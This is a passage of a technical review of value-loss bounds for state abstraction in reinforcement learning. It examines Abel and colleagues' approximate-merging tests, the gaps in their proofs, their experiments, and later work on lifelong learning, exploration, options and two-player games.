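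Abel and colleagues found these tests appealing because they seem to allow merging states whose action values have similar ratios but different magnitudes. The multinomial test fits that description because its shares stay the same when all the action values in a state are multiplied by a constant. Boltzmann shares instead stay the same when a constant is added to all the action values. Two states with action values (1, 1) and (10, 10) pass both tests at ε = 0.

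Merging states with equal shares can still cause a loss. In the earlier example of merging by optimal action, action a was worth 0.1 in state u and 1 in state v, while b was worth 0 in both. Both states have multinomial shares of 1 for a and 0 for b, yet merging them lowered the agent's value in another state by 0.755. If b is instead worth 0.9 in v, the two states have equal Boltzmann shares and the loss is the same.

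Lemmas 3 and 4 of the paper therefore add a condition. The totals in two merged states may differ by at most kε for some constant k. With |A| actions, the stated bounds on the value loss are

- 2ε(|A|/(1−γ) + k)/(1−γ)² for the multinomial test, and
- 2ε(|A|/(1−γ) + εk + k)/(1−γ)² for the Boltzmann test.

States with action values (1, 1) and (10, 10) have identical shares, but their multinomial totals are 2 and 20. This contradicts the third ICML reviewer's argument that the condition is unnecessary because similar shares already imply that the totals differ by at most |A|ε.

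The multinomial bound has a short proof. Write Z1 and Z2 for the totals in two merged states, and p1 and p2 for the shares of some action. Then

Q*(s1, a) − Q*(s2, a) = Z1p1 − Z2p2 = Z1(p1 − p2) + p2(Z1 − Z2).

Since Z1 is at most |A|/(1−γ) and p2 is at most 1, the difference is at most ε(|A|/(1−γ) + k). Lemma 1 with this tolerance gives the stated bound.

The proof also shows that the condition is restrictive. Any two states that meet it have optimal action values within ε(|A|/(1−γ) + k) of each other, so states with similar proportions but clearly different magnitudes do not meet it. At γ = 0.95, Lemma 1 is useful only if this tolerance is below 0.025, which requires ε to be below 0.000625 even with k = 0 and only two actions.

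### The gap in the Boltzmann proof

For the Boltzmann test, Abel and colleagues write e^x as 1 + x plus an error, then drop the errors from the final inequality. They also use |A|/(1−γ) as an upper bound on the sum of the exponentials. Neither step is valid for large x. At γ = 0.95, an action value can reach 20, and e^20 is about 485 million, while 1 + 20 is 21.

The third reviewer objected to this approximation when the proof was only a sketch, and found the sketches for both proportion tests unconvincing. The 2017 version includes more of the algebra but keeps the approximation.

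The resulting claim about action values is false. Suppose ε is one millionth and two states have two actions each, a and b. In the first state, a is worth 20 and b is worth 0. In the second, b is worth 6 and a is worth less than 20 by under a millionth, chosen so that the two states have equal sums of exponentials and k can be 0. The shares differ by about 0.0000008, which is within the tolerance. The proof implies that the action values then differ by at most 0.00004, but the values of b differ by 6.

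A rigorous version of the same argument applies the multinomial identity to the exponentials. Since action values are never negative, they differ by no more than their exponentials do, and the difference is at most

ε(|A|e^(1/(1−γ)) + k).

Together with Lemma 1, this proves that the loss goes to zero as ε does, but the constant is so large that, for two actions at γ = 0.95, the bound is vacuous unless ε is below about 3 × 10⁻¹¹.

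The stated bound on the loss may still hold. In the example, a is far better than b in both states, so the large difference in b's value need not lead to a wrong choice. More generally, the best action in a state has a share of at least 1/|A|, and for small ε its value can differ between merged states by only about ε(|A| + k/|A|). Large differences arise only for actions with tiny shares, which are far from optimal in both states. A proof that treated good and bad actions separately might therefore establish a bound of the stated size, although the published proof does not.

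## Experiments and later uses of the bounds

Abel and colleagues tested merging states with similar optimal action values in five small problems, all with γ = 0.95. They solved each MDP for these values, then went through the states in random order and added each one to an existing cell if their optimal action values were similar enough. They gave all the states in a cell equal weight. The order affects which states are grouped together, so they ran 200 trials for each tolerance in Taxi and Random, and 20 in the other problems. They recorded the number of cells and the value of the lifted policy from the initial state.

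| Problem | Ground states | Task | Effect of merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| NChain | 10 | Advance to the end of a chain for a reward of 1, or return to the start for 0.2; each action has the opposite effect 20% of the time | Fewer states, no loss |
| Upworld | 40 | Climb to the top row of a grid | 10 states at ε = 0, no loss |
| Minefield | 40 | Move up in the top row for a reward of 1; five mined squares give 0 and all other moves 0.2 | Fewer states, almost no loss |
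| Taxi | 626 | Take passengers to their destinations | Fewer states and no loss for ε between 0.02 and 0.025, then a sharp loss |
| Random | 100 | Choose among three actions, each leading to one of two randomly selected states | No reduction at ε = 0, then a gradual exchange of value for size |

Abel and colleagues attribute the contrast between Taxi and Random to their rewards. In Taxi, the agent earns nothing until it reaches the goal. If merging states removes information the agent needs, such as whether a passenger is on board, it may never reach the goal. In Random, many policies are close to optimal, so an agent that can no longer follow the best one still has good alternatives.

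### How the losses compare with the bound

At γ = 0.95, the bound in Lemma 1 is 800ε. Over the range of ε where Taxi shrank without any loss, the bound therefore rises from 16 to 20, the largest value possible. The bound is probably even looser for Taxi. If completing the task gives a single reward of 1 and ends it, no state is worth more than 1, and the bound exceeds 1 when ε is above 0.00125.

The paper's diagrams of the merged problems use a tolerance of 0.03 for Taxi and 0.5 for other problems, which give bounds of 24 and 400. The experiments thus show that the loss is often small where the bound is vacuous, but not that the bound predicts the loss. The Upworld diagram does not illustrate approximate merging. With a reward of 1, the two most similar rows differ by 0.70, so a tolerance of 0.5 merges only states with identical action values.

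Abel and colleagues did not test the other three types of similarity, reasoning that their proofs reduce each to similarity of optimal action values. For similarity of models and of Boltzmann distributions, however, the published reductions give tolerances that are too small, so the results for a given ε do not carry over as the paper implies.

None of the experiments could show that abstraction saves computation, because each began by solving the MDP. Abel came closer in his thesis, where he measured how long value iteration took with and without an abstraction as four problems grew larger. Value iteration recalculates all the values repeatedly until they settle. Abstraction cut the time sharply in Upworld and in a grid of rooms with an irrelevant colour variable, and by less in an ordinary grid of rooms and in Random. The resulting policies were equally good in all four problems. The times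 do not include the work of finding the abstraction.

### Finding an abstraction

Abel (2019), in *A Theory of State Abstraction for Reinforcement Learning*, says that a useful abstraction should make planning or learning faster, preserve the quality of the solution, and be easy to construct. He credits the 2016 bounds with meeting the second of these requirements.

Constructing an abstraction is difficult even for an agent that knows the optimal action values. Because similarity within a tolerance is not transitive, there may be many ways to divide the states into cells, and finding the division with the fewest cells is NP-hard. Abel, Arumugam and colleagues (2018), in *State Abstractions for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this problem with a transitive test. They divide the range of possible values into buckets of width d and merge two states only if, for every action, their optimal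 values fall into the same bucket. Values in the same bucket differ by at most d, so Lemma 1 applies with ε = d.

Comparing every pair of states once is enough to find the smallest set of cells for this stricter test. However, a bucket boundary can separate states that are almost identical. With buckets of width 0.1, for example, states with values of 0, 0.1 and 0.2 all stay separate. For each action, a boundary can split an original cell at most once, so bucketing produces at most 2^|A| times as many cells as the best possible division (8 times for three actions, 64 times for six).

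Sorting states into buckets still requires their optimal action values, which the 2018 paper obtains from earlier tasks. An agent faces a series of tasks from the same distribution, with the same states and actions but possibly different rewards and transitions. It solves a sample of them and merges two states if they pass the test in at least a fraction 1−δ of the sample. The theorem requires about 300 solved tasks to estimate this fraction for one pair of states to within 0.1, with a 10% chance of error.

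The accompanying bound on the expected loss is weak because it includes a term of 3δ times the largest possible value, which is 30% of that value at δ = 0.1. Its proof also has a gap, because it substitutes the probability that one pair of states fails the test for the probability that the whole abstraction fails. With many merged pairs, the chance that at least one fails can be much higher.

In the experiments, abstraction helped when the states contained irrelevant information. One set of tasks used a grid of four rooms in which the agent could repaint the squares, but their colour affected neither movement nor reward. Abstractions learned from sampled tasks increased the reward that Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, collected over 100 new tasks. In a larger grid without colours, the learned abstractions reduced about 200 states to about 150 and made almost no difference. A hand-made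 abstraction with one cell per room ruined learning in that grid, as one would expect, because it made the agent treat every square in a room alike.

Whether a state variable is irrelevant depends on the reward. An agent rewarded for painting the rooms red would need the colour variable. The 2016 bounds assume a single fixed reward function, so they give no guarantee for an abstraction reused with a different one.

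Later work also addressed two questions that the 2016 paper had left open. One was how far a problem can be compressed. A chapter of Abel's thesis, based on a 2019 paper, treats this as an explicit trade-off and looks for the abstraction that minimises

number of cells + β × expected value loss,

where β is the price of a unit of loss. The loss is measured relative to an expert's policy and averaged over the states that the expert visits, so it can be small even if the abstraction performs badly in states that the expert rarely reaches. The other question was how to learn an abstraction for a group of related problems. Asadi, Abel and Littman (2020), in *Learning State Abstractions for Transfer in Continuous Control*, learn to divide a continuous range of states into a finite number of cells, prove a bound on the value loss, and reuse the cells in new problems.

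### Learning and exploring with merged states

An agent that does not know the MDP must try actions in each state often enough to learn their effects, so fewer states mean fewer state-action pairs to try. Ali Taïga and colleagues quantify this benefit for MBIE-EB, which estimates rewards and transitions from experience and adds a bonus to each action's reward. The bonus shrinks as the agent tries the action more often. They apply the algorithm to the abstract MDP, where it counts visits to cells instead of ground states.

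Let g be a bound on the difference between ground and abstract values, both for the optimal policies and for any policy that depends only on the cell. With high probability, the agent's loss is then at most 3g at all but T time steps, where, apart from logarithmic factors, T is proportional to

|S_A|²|A| / (g³(1−γ)⁶).

The difference between ground and abstract values contributes 2g to the loss, and imperfect learning contributes the remaining g. The number of ground states does not appear in T. Reducing 40 states to 10 cells makes T 16 times smaller for a given g. However, halving g for greater accuracy multiplies T by eight, even if the number of cells stays the same.

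The result applies to the test on models, for which the corrected bound gives a suitable g. It does not apply in general to the test on optimal action values, because that test does not constrain the values of the poor policies an agent follows while learning.

The guarantee also assumes that the agent interacts with the abstract MDP itself. In practice, an agent usually acts in the ground MDP and sees only which cell it is in. Abel's thesis gives an example in which this difference is disastrous for R-Max, an algorithm that assumes the largest possible reward for any action it has not yet tried often enough.

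The example is a chain of three states, s0, s1 and s2, with actions "left", "right" and "loop". Looping in s2 gives a large reward, looping in s0 or s1 gives only 0.001, and moving gives nothing. With γ = 0.95 and rewards scaled so that staying in s2 is worth 1, moving right is worth about 0.90 in s0 and 0.95 in s1. A tolerance of 0.1 allows these two states to share a cell. Suppose that R-Max starts in s0 and tries the actions in rotation:

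1. "Left" keeps it in s0.
2. "Right" takes it to s1.
3. "Loop" keeps it in s1.
4. "Left" returns it to s0, and the cycle continues with "right".

The agent always moves right from s0, so it never reaches s2. It infers that no action leads out of the cell and loops forever for a reward of 0.001.

The merge is harmless if the weights are equal. In that abstract MDP, "right" leads to s2 half the time, and the optimal policy is to keep moving right. But R-Max has in effect learned a different abstract MDP, in which s0 has all the weight for "right". Lemma 1 also covers these weights, so the example does not contradict the lemma. The optimal action values of s0 and s1 differ by almost 0.05, which gives a bound of about 38, even though the largest possible value is 1.

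Starre and colleagues, in *An Analysis of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning From Abstracted Observations*, identify a more general difficulty. Standard guarantees for learning a model treat repeated trials of an action in a state as independent samples. When the agent sees only cells, the samples may not be independent, because merging states can break the Markov property. They use statistical inequalities that allow for this dependence to prove a performance guarantee for R-Max with the test on models. That test would keep s0 and s1 apart at any tolerance below 1, because moving right from s0 leads back to their shared cell, while moving right from s1 leads out of it.

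### Actions that last several steps

A lifted policy has to take the same action throughout a cell. Abel, Umbanhowar and others relaxed this restriction in 2020 by combining state abstraction with options, in work that forms a chapter of Abel's thesis. An option is a policy that the agent follows until a stopping condition is met. The options in this work start in a cell and run until the agent leaves it. They can choose different actions in different ground states, so the agent needs to treat the cell as a single state only when it selects an option.

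The third step of the proof of Lemma 1 shows why this can limit the loss. Suppose that every cell has an option that loses at most ε from any of its states if the agent acts optimally afterwards. An agent that always selects such options loses at most ε each time, and each option lasts at least one step. Its largest loss L therefore satisfies L ≤ ε + γL, so L ≤ ε/(1−γ). At γ = 0.95 this is 20ε, compared with 800ε in Lemma 1. The two bounds are not quite comparable, because ε here measures the quality of the options rather than the similarity of the states. Good options also have to be found, which may require solving a smaller planning problem within each cell.

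### Games between two players

Ishibashi and colleagues tested their extension to two-player games on simplified soccer played on a 4 × 5 grid. The scorer gets 1 point and the opponent −1. With γ = 0.9, they solved the game, merged its 760 states greedily by optimal action values, and computed strategies for the merged game. The number of states fell almost linearly as ε increased, reaching 1 at ε = 2.

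For tolerances below 0.6, the duality gap was close to that of the original game. At higher tolerances it was much larger, often because the players repeated the same moves without making progress, which an opponent with access to the full game could exploit. These gaps are Q-learning estimates, because computing them exactly was too demanding. As in the 2016 experiments, the bound does not explain the good results. At ε = 0.2 it is 2,400, although the gap in this game cannot exceed 2.

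Ishibashi and colleagues also extend the other three tests. Their proof for similar models contains essentially the same error as the 2016 proof, because it applies the limit for each cell to the ground states within it. Their bound on the gap,

4ε(1 + γ(|S|−1))/(1−γ)³,

is nevertheless true, and the method of Ali Taïga and colleagues gives a smaller one. If one player keeps to the strategy from the merged game, the other faces an ordinary MDP. The corrected calculation then limits what that player can gain to ε(1 + γ(|S_A|−1))/(1−γ)². Adding the two players' possible gains bounds the gap by twice this amount.

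The Boltzmann test fares better in the new setting. Ishibashi and colleagues' bound contains the factor e^(2/(1−γ)), which is absent from the 2016 bound. At γ = 0.9 this factor is about 485 million, so the bound has almost no practical use, but one would expect such a constant from a proof that does not replace e^x with 1 + x. For the multinomial test, they add the condition that the sum of the action values in each state stays a fixed distance from zero.

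### Recent uses

*Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space* (2025) uses the 2016 result as a lemma for problems with many states and very many actions. Its method restricts the agent to a representative subset of the actions, then merges states with similar optimal values to make planning manageable. The bound on the expected loss includes separate terms for the effect of merging.

*What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) draws on the 2016 test for similar models. In active inference, an agent chooses actions both to reach preferred outcomes and to reduce its uncertainty. The paper measures the largest differences in reward and in transitions between states in the same cell. For transitions, it sums the differences over all the cells the agent might enter, which avoids the 2016 test's dependence on the number of cells. The resulting bound on the loss in one episode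 is tight up to a constant factor.

*What Information Buys in Active Inference* also cites Abel and colleagues for the standard simulation argument, although that argument is closer to the corrected proof by Ali Taïga and colleagues than to the original.

*Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies agents that train on small problems and then face larger ones. It refines Lemma 1 with a bound on the value loss that depends on how often the optimal policy and the abstract policy visit each state and action when the starting state is drawn from a given distribution. Lemma 1 covers the worst starting state, which the agent may never encounter.
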